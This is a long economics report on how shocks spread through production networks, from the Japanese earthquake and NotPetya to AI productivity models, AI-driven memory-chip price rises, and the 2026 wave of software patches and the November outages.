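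To estimate the total loss, Carvalho and colleagues put these elasticities into a model of the whole economy. They assumed that the disaster destroyed 32.5% of the buildings and equipment of firms in the area, the middle of a range based on government estimates. The model gives a loss of 0.47 percentage points of GDP growth. Without links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, it gives a loss of 0.21 points, so in the model these links more than double the loss.

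This doubling is compatible with the sales-share view. The model's formula starts from firms' sales shares, averaged before and after the shock as in Baqaee and Farhi's calculations, and adds a term for how hard inputs are to replace. Because sales shares already include indirect effects, evidence of how far shocks travel matters most to someone who looks only at the region's own output or wants to know which firms will suffer.

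An individual firm would hardly have noticed most of these losses. Carvalho and colleagues note that 2 to 3 points is about a tenth of the usual variation in a firm's sales growth. The total was large because so many firms lost a little. A survey asking firms whether the earthquake had harmed them might have missed many of the distant effects.

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied how the same earthquake affected US factories owned by Japanese multinationals. These factories relied on parts from Japan, and their output fell roughly in proportion to their imports because they could hardly replace the missing parts in the following months. Japanese parent companies often make such parts specifically for their own factories, so this result probably applies less well to standard goods.

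### The NotPetya cyberattack

Damage can also enter a firm through its software. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive code, known as NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russia's military. The code made computers unusable and spread by itself through company networks, reaching many multinational firms through their offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and some of its port terminals could not handle containers for days.

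Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, in *Pirates without Borders* (2023), compared customers of companies damaged by the NotPetya cyberattack with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped. The customers' profits fell, and their combined loss was about four times that of the damaged companies. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Many covered the shortfall with their cash and bank loans, and the attack led to lasting changes in who bought from whom.

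The ratio of four is not directly comparable with the $2.40 for American disasters, because profits usually fall by a larger percentage than sales when a firm still has to pay its staff and rent. The case is more useful for showing how two networks can combine. The damage entered companies through software, then spread through ordinary trade to customers who had never used M.E.Doc. Sales of an accounting program in Ukraine are tiny compared with world output, so M.E.Doc's sales share would not have predicted losses on this scale.

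### Cheap computers in the 1990s

The spread of cheap computers in the 1990s is a better guide to gains from AI than disasters and cyberattacks are, because it was a favourable and lasting shock that reached many industries. In the second half of the decade, computers improved and fell in price faster than in the first half, and American businesses bought many more of them. Output per hour of work also grew about 1 percentage point a year faster.

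Growth accounting divides an increase in output per worker among its sources. When a computer maker produces a faster machine at the same cost, the method records a gain in the computer industry's total factor productivity (TFP). When a bank buys more computing power, its staff produce more because they have better equipment, and the method counts this as growth from added capital. The bank's own TFP need not change. By this method, much of the gain in computer-using industries comes from the computer makers' progress, passed on through lower prices.

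Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology together explained about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration in US labour productivity growth. Kevin Stiroh compared industries in 2002 and found that virtually all of the acceleration came from those that produced the technology or used it most intensively. Robert Gordon was more sceptical, arguing in 2000 that the improvement was concentrated among makers of durable goods, including computers, and that the new technology had done surprisingly little for productivity growth in the other 88% of the economy.

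Output per hour cannot show whether the gains stopped at the firms that bought the computers, though Stiroh's result seems to suggest they did. Suppose cheaper computers make banking cheaper, and a hairdresser pays less for her bank account. Her costs fall and she may charge her customers less, but she gives the same number of haircuts per hour, so industry productivity figures would show no gain in hairdressing. There is therefore good evidence on how much computers raised productivity, but poor evidence on how far the savings travelled.

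Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity growth rose, and the faster growth lasted about ten years.

### Comparing the cases

The next table gives each result as the indirect effect per unit of direct effect. For Chinese imports, this is the ratio of 6.4 minus the industry's own loss.

| Case | Indirect effect per unit of direct effect | Furthest effect found | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
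| Chinese imports | 5.4 in value added, or about 2 if the standard model holds | Suppliers, with all steps combined | Over ten years |
| American disasters | 2.4 in sales | Customers, and those customers' other suppliers | Three to five quarters after the disaster |
| Japanese earthquake | 1.2 in GDP | Four steps toward customers and suppliers | Within a year |
| NotPetya | About 4 in profits | Customers | Lasting changes of supplier |
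| Cheap computers | No comparable figure | Industries that used many computers | About a decade |

The earthquake has the lowest ratio but the longest measured reach. The ratio is low partly because GDP, unlike sales, does not count the same parts more than once. This makes 1.2 the most suitable figure for estimating the loss to a whole economy, though it depends on the model and on the estimate of destroyed capital. The direct loss in this ratio also includes losses that spread between firms within the disaster area.

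In every case with a ratio of indirect to direct effects, the indirect effects appear to be at least as large as the direct ones. The evidence that indirect effects remain large beyond the first customer is weaker. It comes mainly from one earthquake, and the American data neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### How far a disaster can stand in for an AI shock

An AI outage most closely resembles a disaster because it is sudden, harmful and usually temporary. Barrot and Sauvagnat's finding on specific inputs suggests that firms tied to one model would lose most. Stocks of parts delayed the losses after American disasters, but firms cannot store an AI service, so losses would start sooner. An outage of a few hours might also end before its effects reached a second step in the supply chain, whereas recovery in north-east Japan took months.

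Firms also prepare for dangers they know. Barrot and Sauvagnat found weaker effects in areas where disasters struck often. If AI outages become common, firms may arrange alternatives, so later outages could cause smaller losses than early ones. NotPetya is the closest match for a software failure because it reached many firms in several countries within hours. The outages of November 2026 were similar, though hurried repairs rather than an attacker may have caused them.

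A lasting fall in the cost of AI is different because buyers have years to adjust. Carvalho and colleagues estimate how easily firms replace one purchased input with another, and compare their result with estimates from two other studies.

| Time to adjust | Firms | Elasticity between purchased inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | American factories of Japanese multinationals | 0.20 to 0.62 |
| A year | Japanese firms after the earthquake | 1.18 |
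| Seven years | Indian factories, broad types of material | 4.7 to 8 |

The countries, firms and inputs differ, so time does not explain the whole increase. Still, estimates from the months after a disaster will probably understate how far firms reorganise around cheaper AI. They also come only from losses, so they cannot show what happens to gains. When inputs are hard to replace, a positive shock raises output by less than a negative shock of the same size lowers it, so reversing the sign of a disaster estimate would exaggerate the benefit. The spread of computers in the 1990s is a better guide, even if it was slower than the spread of AI has been.

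The growth of Chinese imports may be the closest measured case to AI taking work away from a supplier. The imports were cheaper and permanently took sales from American producers in many industries. Acemoglu and colleagues found large losses among those producers' suppliers. Their estimates for the producers' customers pointed to gains but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Similarly, a translation agency that loses its clients to AI could quickly cut its own orders, while the savings of thousands of clients would be hard to detect. The comparison is limited because imports replaced American products, whereas AI can also help existing producers work faster.

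None of these cases shows what happens when a shock reaches nearly every firm at once. Most of the American disasters affected less than 10% of the country's jobs, and the earthquake mainly damaged a region that produced 4.6% of Japan's output. Firms elsewhere could therefore supply some of what was missing, as foreign producers did when Germany lost its Russian gas. In an earlier draft of the earthquake study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to find new ones. New partners would help much less if they relied on the same failed AI model.

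Carvalho and colleagues used their model to forecast the effects of an expected earthquake in central Japan, an industrial region, for several sizes of disaster area. If it struck 27,812 firms, GDP growth would fall by 0.48 percentage points. If it struck 95,640, or 3.4 times as many, growth would fall by 2.17 points, or 4.5 times as much. The loss may grow faster than the number of firms simply because the larger areas contain more important firms. In the model, firms can also replace inputs equally easily however many suppliers have failed, so it could understate the harm from a very wide shock.

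A shock that reaches everyone is also harder to measure. After the earthquake, economists could compare affected firms with firms at least five steps away in the production network. If most firms use AI or buy from firms that do, few are far enough away to serve as a comparison. Researchers could still compare firms that depend heavily on AI with those that depend on it less, but this would miss any gain or loss common to both. The difference between the two groups could be small even if AI had greatly changed the whole economy.

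## AI cost savings and AI investment across sectors so far

Because AI leaves so few firms unaffected, economists have mostly estimated its effects across sectors with models rather than by comparing firms. They usually take the gains that workers made with AI in experiments, convert them into a gain for each sector, and use an input-output table to calculate how those gains spread. These models count what firms save by using AI but leave out the building of data centres, which by 2026 was affecting other sectors more visibly than the savings were.

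### The OECD's estimate

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated how much AI could add to American productivity over ten years. They work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For each sector, they calculate:

gain in productivity = gain on a task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms that adopt AI

A task is exposed if AI lets people do it much faster. The estimate uses a 30% productivity gain on exposed tasks, based on experiments whose results ranged from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. It also assumes that 23% or 40% of firms will adopt AI, based on how fast electricity, computers and the internet spread.

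*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a later study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, uses the same method and puts the exposed share at 50% to 80% in finance, software and similar services, and at 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The lower end of each range covers the language models of 2023 alone, and the upper end includes software built around them. At the upper end, with 40% adoption, productivity rises over ten years by 30% × 80% × 40% = 9.6% in finance and by 3.6% in construction.

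To add up these gains, the OECD economists use a model that builds on Baqaee and Farhi's. Firms combine their own labour and capital with inputs from other sectors, and buyers can only partly replace one product with another. The total has three parts. The direct effect weights each sector's gain by its share of GDP. The input-output effect is the additional gain from weighting by sales relative to GDP instead, which gives larger weights. The third is usually negative, because sectors that improve slowly come to make up more of GDP, as in Baumol's cost disease.

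In Filippucci, Gal and Schief's main scenarios, AI adds between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, compared with Acemoglu's upper estimate of less than 0.07 points. It adds more to growth in output per worker, 0.4 to 0.9 points a year, because firms also invest more when productivity rises. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), an update that covers 65 American industries, raises the top of the TFP range to 0.9 points.

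### When slow sectors hold the total down

The drag from slow sectors depends on how uneven the gains are and how easily buyers can switch between products. The table illustrates both effects with the rise in total output over ten years in a simplified economy. In this economy, no sector buys from another, workers stay in their jobs, and the most exposed services make up a quarter of GDP, as they do in the United States.

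| Productivity gains | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% in a quarter of the economy, 3.6% in the rest | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 100% in a quarter of the economy, none in the rest | 18.9% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

With gains like those in the OECD's calculation, the drag is small even if buyers can hardly switch. It becomes large when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy and hardly at all in the rest. The OECD economists therefore included scenarios designed to produce a larger drag. The most uneven one, described in *Miracle or Myth?*, a set of slides on the same work (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), assumes that AI raises productivity on exposed tasks by 100% in the three most exposed sectors and by 14% elsewhere, that demand hardly responds to prices, and that workers and machines cannot move between sectors. When workers cannot leave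 the sectors with the largest gains, output there grows more, prices fall further and those sectors' share of GDP shrinks more, which increases the drag.

The slides also show that productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose about ninefold between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of GDP fell only from 2.2% to 1.7%. If the industry's prices fell in line with productivity and nothing else changed, this implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. The estimate is rough because foreign trade also affected the industry's size. It is still much higher than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, and it would mean little drag.

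### How much the network adds in Finland

*GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) applies the OECD's sector gains to Finland for 2023 to 2033 and separates the input-output effect from the direct one. The model has three sectors: information technology, other goods and traditional services. Without AI, Finnish GDP in the model grows by 1.86% a year.

| Scenario | Extra GDP growth a year |
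|---|---|
| 23% of firms adopt AI, which saves labour | 0.14 points |
| 23% of firms adopt AI, which saves labour and capital | 0.22 points |
| 40% of firms adopt more capable AI, which saves labour | 0.44 points |

The direct and input-output effects are about equal in all three scenarios. Each effect adds roughly 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the first two scenarios and 0.2 in the third. The rest of the extra GDP growth comes mainly from investment, because output per worker in the model rises 1.75 to 1.94 times as much as TFP.

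The input-output effect in Kuusi's results comes from comparing two ways of weighting sectors, by sales share and by share of GDP. It accounts for half of the productivity gain, but that doesn't mean half of the gain arises outside the sectors that use AI, and we can infer little from it about who ends up with the savings. In the invented economy of software firms, banks and shops, software firms buy nothing from other firms, so their share of GDP equals their sales share, 0.176. A gain in software therefore has no input-output effect, yet about 72% of it reaches households through banks and shops.

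Kuusi finds almost no drag from slow sectors, partly because firms in the model spend fixed proportions of their costs on each input. Kuusi defends this assumption with Finnish data from 1995 to 2005, when these proportions hardly changed although computers became much cheaper, but adds that a model with more sectors might show a larger drag.

A fourth scenario shows how sensitive such estimates are. If automation also moves one percentage point of firms' costs from labour to information technology, annual GDP growth is 1.28 percentage points higher than without AI. TFP accounts for about 1 point of the increase, including 0.9 points that belong to neither the direct nor the input-output effect. Kuusi notes that there is little evidence for lasting shifts of this kind. The scenario also assumes that foreign firms don't make this shift, which gives Finland a competitive advantage it would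 lose if they did.

These estimates all rely on experiments with early AI tools and judgements about what the models of 2023 could do. AI systems have improved much since then, so the estimated direct gains are probably too low. The ratio between direct and input-output effects is less affected, because doubling every sector's gain roughly doubles both.

### Gains that arrive through imports

Countries can also import cheaper software. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) modelled 45 sectors in 76 countries with 2019 input-output data, and estimated how much AI would raise real income per person over ten years. In their central scenario, the gain ranges from 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year across OECD countries, with Mexico and Colombia near the bottom and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg near the top.

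They divide each country's gain into three parts. The domestic part comes from higher productivity at home, and the foreign part from cheaper imports. The foreign part adds about 3 to 4 percentage points over the decade in Luxembourg and Ireland, and 1 to 1.5 points in countries such as Greece and Mexico. That smaller amount still makes up about half of the total gain in some Central and Eastern European countries and more than half in some Latin American ones. The third part, which they call the allocation effect, is the gain or loss from changes in what the country can sell abroad and at what price.

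To test whether a country could benefit from other countries' AI progress without adopting AI itself, Filippucci and colleagues then switched off AI adoption in one country at a time. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year, because losses on exports almost cancelled the savings on imports.

Suppose a country without AI sells $100 of consulting abroad and uses the money to buy software. If AI makes foreign software 10% cheaper, the $100 buys about 11% more of it. But if AI also lets foreign consultants charge 10% less, the country has to match their price, so it earns $90 for the same work and can buy only as much software as before. In the model, Britain, which exports a lot of finance, and Israel, which exports a lot of software, each lose about 0.2 points a year from this loss of competitiveness. A firm that doesn't use AI faces the same two forces, because its suppliers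 charge less and its rivals undercut it.

The foreign gains depend on AI companies passing savings on to their customers. Filippucci and colleagues assume enough competition for this to happen, and they leave out the cost of producing AI. If a few suppliers kept much of the saving as profit, importers would gain less and the suppliers' home countries would gain more.

In the OECD and Finnish models, most sectors use AI themselves, which makes it hard to isolate the gains that spread through purchases. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2026) simulates a world of 163 industries in which only the digital industries become more productive, so any gains elsewhere must spread from them. GDP rises, but gross output, which counts goods again each time one firm sells them to another, rises more. Value added falls in some industries in some countries.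 Growth in sales between firms would therefore be a poor measure of how much those firms have benefited from AI.

### What had happened in the United States by mid-2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in American data, relying mostly on analysis from June 2026. They found that firms were adopting AI rapidly, but most used it lightly or not at all. American productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The effect of AI on total productivity appeared small. Effects on jobs were also small and mixed, with some signs of an effect on early-career workers.

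This finding is consistent with the models. The OECD's lower estimate is an average gain of 0.25 points a year over a decade, and new technologies usually spread slowly at first, so the gain in the first years would be even smaller and hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting effects. They point out that AI already seems to speed up research, for example on proteins and on AI itself, an effect the OECD and Finnish estimates don't include.

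Adopting AI can also temporarily lower measured productivity. If a firm with 100 employees moves five of them from production to reorganising its data, its output falls by about 5% while its wage bill stays the same. The firm is building something useful, but the statistics mostly record the cost. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, calls this dip a "productivity J-curve" and asks whether the economy is now in it.

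Carollo and colleagues report that American software prices have risen, whereas they fell in the invented economy. They suggest that the rise may partly reflect added AI features. A bank that pays 10% more for a program that does 20% more work is still better off, but it saves money only if it uses the extra features. Prices have fallen more clearly for made-to-order programming, such as the work of India's IT companies.

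### From data centres to phones and cars

The prices of goods that data centres need have risen much more visibly. Carollo and colleagues found that price increases for these goods and for software were together large enough to raise overall inflation. Memory chips are the best-documented case, and their effects can be traced from AI companies to households.

The chain begins with investment. In 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Oracle committed about $300 billion to chip supply chains, power grids and specialised workers, according to Liberty Street Economics, and heavy spending continued into 2026. As memory makers switched to making chips for AI, ordinary memory became scarce, and its price in the Hong Kong shop mentioned earlier roughly quadrupled.

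A rise in memory prices hurts a manufacturer more when memory makes up a larger share of its product's cost. Suppose a laptop costs $800 to make, including $60 of memory, and a car costs $30,000, including $100 of memory. If memory prices quadruple, the laptop costs $180 (22.5%) more to make and the car $300 (1%) more. The laptop maker can raise its price, accept a lower profit or put in less memory. Halving the memory would limit the increase to $60, but the customer would get a worse computer.

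The carmaker has fewer ways to cut its memory use, since a car's electronics need a certain amount to work. Memory is 1% of the car's cost, so the carmaker will probably pay the higher price if it can get the chips. If it can't get them at any price, it cannot finish the car and loses many times the cost of the memory. Memory's share of spending before the shortage would be a poor predictor of either manufacturer's losses, just as oil's share in 1972 was for the losses of the 1970s.

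Liberty Street Economics reported that by May 2026 the higher costs were raising the prices of consumer electronics. By October, they had reached General Motors and Ford. Manufacturers' costs may remain high for several years if supply stays tight through 2028, as Samsung expects.

The evidence is weaker further along the supply chain. Both groups of Federal Reserve economists attribute the rise in memory prices to demand from AI, and the timing and the memory makers' change of production support this. Phone and laptop prices have also risen, and higher memory prices are a plausible cause, but this section has no estimate of how much of the increase comes from memory. For cars, memory may be only a small part of the costs the companies reported.

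Productivity statistics would show almost nothing of the rise in memory prices, the clearest effect of AI on other sectors so far. If memory plants make as many chips as before and sell them to whoever pays most, no productivity has been lost. The chips that carmakers and laptop makers can no longer afford go to data centres, and memory makers earn the higher price. A large part of the effect is therefore a transfer from buyers of memory to its makers, and from countries that import it to countries that export it. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of roughly zero for the world as a whole, but a family that pays more for a phone is worse off unless it owns shares in a memory company.

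### Electricity and borrowed money

Data centres also need electricity, and Liberty Street Economics notes signs that AI is raising both energy use and energy prices. Electricity is expensive to move over long distances, so a new data centre mainly affects homes and firms on the same part of the grid, whereas a shortage of memory chips, which are cheap to ship, affects buyers everywhere. If the effect on electricity became national, it would reach almost every sector. American households and firms spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so a 5% rise in the cost of supplying it would lower output by about 0.1% at first order. *AI Meets Trade* leaves out limits on energy supply, which could slow the spread of AI.

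The investment boom has also created financial links, which input-output tables leave out. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on investment than they earned from their operations. In late 2025, AI companies raised more than $100 billion of new debt. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers hold much of it in several forms, including bonds and loans backed by data-centre leases. If AI earns less than lenders expect, these investors would lose on all of them at once. Orders for memory and power equipment would also fall, leaving suppliers that had expanded to meet them with spare capacity.

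### Firms that trade with AI users

The most direct test of whether AI savings spread would compare firms whose suppliers or customers use AI with otherwise similar firms. The evidence so far is weak. The experiments behind the models mostly measure the workers who use an AI tool and don't track whether the savings reach other firms. If a customer-service agent answers 14% more questions, the agency's clients may pay less, the agency may make more profit, or callers may wait less.

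Cognizant's agreement to share its AI savings with Daimler Truck shows that a customer can receive part of a supplier's gain. But customers that negotiate such discounts have a reason to talk about them, and those that get none rarely say so. A price agreement also doesn't show whether the customer then produced more, charged less or earned a higher profit.

*AI Meets Trade* cites an older study that comes closer to measuring how AI affects firms that did not deploy it. In 2019, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that machine translation had increased international trade on a large online marketplace. The marketplace deployed the AI, and its sellers could reach foreign buyers without translating anything themselves. But the study covers one service on one platform, and it predates today's language models.

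A firm may also learn to use AI from its suppliers. A shop that buys from a warehouse company with an AI system, for example, may adopt a similar one to manage its own stock. Filippucci and colleagues modeled this by letting adoption rise faster in countries that import from heavier users of AI. They had no measurement of the effect for AI, so they first used one from research on how patented inventions spread between countries, which produced small additional gains. They then made the effect about six times stronger, choosing the value that would raise adoption in Latin America to the level of the slowest EU countries. This tripled Mexico's gain and increased the gains of several Central and Eastern European countries by about 30% to 40%. These larger gains show what strong learning would do, but they are not evidence that it happens.

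Researchers could get better evidence by linking existing tax records, like those from Hungary and Ecuador, to surveys of which firms use AI. They could then check whether a firm's costs and sales change after its main supplier adopts AI. The surveys are the harder part because national statistical offices ask different questions about AI. Some count any use, while others count only regular use in a firm's core business.

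## AI vulnerability discovery and the software patches of 2026

Savings are hard to trace from one firm to the next, but extra work is easier because firms have to hire people to do it. The software repairs of 2026 are the fullest case so far of an AI capability creating work in sectors far from where anyone used it. They began with an AI model that only a few organisations could use and kept software makers, banks and government agencies busy for the rest of the year. They may also have caused some of the outages that hit the United States in November.

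### From a restricted model to 100,000 flaws

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. It withheld the model from everyone else because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

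Mythos Preview was probably not the only cause of what followed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Other AI models could find flaws too, and more people were using them to look.

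The 100,000 flaws disclosed by 13 November average about 315 a day, up from fewer than 137 in 2025. The count includes flaws that people found without AI, and attackers never use most flaws. Cisco Talos, a security research group, made this point in October by putting "Discovery ≠ Exploitation" in the title of its quarterly review. But firms can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, so they have to assess far more than the few that are exploited.

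Each report goes first to whoever maintains the software. Many widely used programs are open source, meaning anyone may use and change them, and small teams or volunteers often maintain them. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Mistaken reports also take time, since the maintainer has to investigate them before rejecting them.

AI made finding software flaws much easier than the steps that follow. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Jeff Collins, the head of an IT company, as saying that AI finds flaws at machine speed "while our testing and deployment safeguards remain stuck at human speed". Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, adds that an AI may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. Testing has become the weak link, as Jones and others use the term.

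The work also multiplies as it moves downstream. If the maintainers of a free component spend 100 hours on a repair, and 10,000 organisations each spend 10 hours testing and installing it, the users' work comes to 100,000 hours, a thousand times the maintainers'. Two cases from the autumn followed this pattern. In October, critical flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites, set off a global scramble that CNBC called AI's "Black October". In November, as Hendrix and Faler note, researchers found a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of the 500 largest American companies use. Because PHP is free, a ranking by sales share leaves it out.

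### Record numbers of fixes

Software companies also issued more patches than ever before. The growth is clear in Microsoft's figures because the company releases most of its security fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday.

| Monthly release | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 170 |
| July 2026 | 622 |
| September 2026 | 974 |
| October 2026 | 1,411 |

The 2025 figure comes from *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the July figure, a record at the time, comes from Hendrix and Faler. The September figure is from *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* (Harper, 2026), and the October figure is from *Microsoft Fixes 1411 Security Vulnerabilities And 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Nair, 2026). Microsoft's monthly fixes grew about eightfold in a year, while disclosed flaws across all software roughly doubled. One possible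 reason for the gap is that people point AI first at the software that most firms use. Another is that the annual count includes the months before April.

Microsoft's September patches caused problems with Remote Desktop, which lets people control a computer from elsewhere, and with virtual machines and USB audio (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday*). Microsoft had to issue an emergency update to fix these problems. No attacker was involved, and the firms affected were those that had installed the patches promptly.

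Such breakages could grow faster than the number of fixes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 fix in 100 would break something at a firm and that the firm's testers catch nine out of ten of those. With 170 fixes a month, a bad one gets through about every six months. With 1,411 fixes and the same catch rate, about 1.4 get through each month. If the testers, with eight times as much to check, catch only half of the bad fixes, about 7 get through each month, roughly 40 times the original rate. A firm can avoid this decline in testing by hiring more testers, or by installing fixes more slowly, which leaves known flaws open for longer.

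### What the repairs cost a bank

Bank of America chose to hire people to install the updates. If each of the roughly 4,000 contractors and staff on the work cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $800 million, or about 1% of the bank's roughly $70 billion in annual expenses. The extra cost is probably lower, because some of the staff would have been installing updates anyway.

In the invented economy, a 1% rise in every bank's costs would raise shop prices by only 0.1%. The patch wave therefore had only a small effect through prices on everyone beyond the banks. It could do serious damage further downstream only if the patches failed or attackers got in before firms installed them.

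Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has complained that using frontier AI for cyber defence is like buying fire extinguishers from arsonists (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*, 2026). Banks pay AI companies for tools that protect them from a danger that AI has increased, so part of the banks' extra cost is revenue for the sector where the shock began. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the flaws were already in the software and somebody might have found them anyway.

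The speed of the changes may be a bigger problem than their cost. On 5 December, at a defence conference in California, Dimon said that companies were changing their systems ten times as fast as before, that staff were tired after half a year of intense work, and that mistakes would become ten times as likely, according to CFi.CN's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙警告* (2026). He added that smaller banks, and banks that rely on power and telecoms companies, were poorly prepared. His tenfold estimate would mean that staff make as many errors per change as before, so if they are exhausted, the increase could be larger.

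### The outages of November 2026

Five large failures came within six days.

| Date | What failed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and Teams services | More than 70 countries, for almost 24 hours |
| 13 November | Radar and communications at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 17 of 22 regional centres; all US departures halted |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | About 90,000 complaints, 165 times the normal number |
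| 17 November | The internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Employees of the agency |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | About 81,000 complaints |

Many people blamed the outages on the rush to repair software. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) covered disruptions to work, banking and travel. Stanciuc relays a report in *The Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives and the NSA had also blamed the fixes, telling members of Congress that they had temporarily overwhelmed systems. The newspaper cited three people familiar with private talks. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that some of the outages came from "a deluge of patches".

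The evidence is strongest for the NSA, which described the outage of its classified communications network as a temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to work on patching PHP, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a kind of maintenance. If Clayton is right, this case includes every step of the chain: flaws in a free component, a rush to repair it, and the failure of a network whose users had no part in finding the flaws. The NSA said that its mission-critical capabilities kept working, so the outage seems to have done limited damage.

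JPMorgan Chase first blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were behind the "banking outages". Dimon's account in December partly supports this. He said a faulty software upgrade had caused the outage, and gave it as an example of what happens when companies hurry to defend themselves against AI. But an upgrade is not always a security fix, and he did not say which flaw, if any, this one was meant to close. Banks also have reason to prefer this explanation, because urgent security work is a better excuse than poor testing.

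The trouble at Chase spread to other banks, but not far. The bank's spokesman said that other banks saw delays only in transactions with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Zelle, a payment service that several large banks own, was working normally, although some payments through it arrived late. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week, but Bussewitz and Sweet found that Bank of America's services were working. Customers whose payments to Chase failed may have blamed their own bank. The shock seems to have reached Chase's direct partners and faded within a day.

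Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows, in a configuration that only its email service used. Three ordinary events coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the email system's servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Under that load, the defect made servers stop responding. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the defect was months old and that recovery attempts also failed. The maintenance may have included security fixes, and an earlier update may have introduced the defect, but neither is established. The outage also affected Microsoft Defender, a security product, which raised concern that firms might have missed attack warnings.

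The official findings suggest that AI did not cause the FAA's ground stop. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, who leads the agency, told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began with a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. By his account, technicians tried to install it on 21 October and failed. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flawed fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly. This set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The flood spread through the network until controllers at 17 centres had unreliable radar and radio.

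L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router. It says that recently moving one circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators that poor monitoring of the network had also contributed. These accounts differ over who was at fault, but all describe the replacement of old equipment, which L3Harris had been doing for years at thousands of sites. None involves a flaw that AI found, so Reuters' experts, who spoke before these findings, were probably wrong about air travel.

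The FAA failure is still a good example of a cascade. One device at a remote site stopped departures in the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. The backup line, which was supposed to limit the damage, helped spread it.

Apple said that a faulty internal update had caused its outage. It did not say what the update was for.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the failures were distinct and had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Warner thought that AI was pushing organisations to patch everything at once. Both could be right, because a failed patch at the NSA and a failed upgrade at a bank have separate technical causes, even if the same pressure hurried the people who installed them. Nobody has shown that the FAA or Microsoft was under this pressure.

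### Whether there were more outages than usual

Failures can cluster within a week by chance as well as through a common cause. Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, received 6.4 million American reports in the week to 17 November, four times the usual number. Mark Giles, who directs research at its parent company, nevertheless told Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

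He relies mainly on the longer record. Downdetector counts an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 American reports in a day. Such outages happen a little more than once a week, but the week in November had four. If large outages came at random at that rate, there would be a week with four or more once or twice a year. In the previous year, Christmas week and one week in June had more than four, so November was not exceptional. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022.

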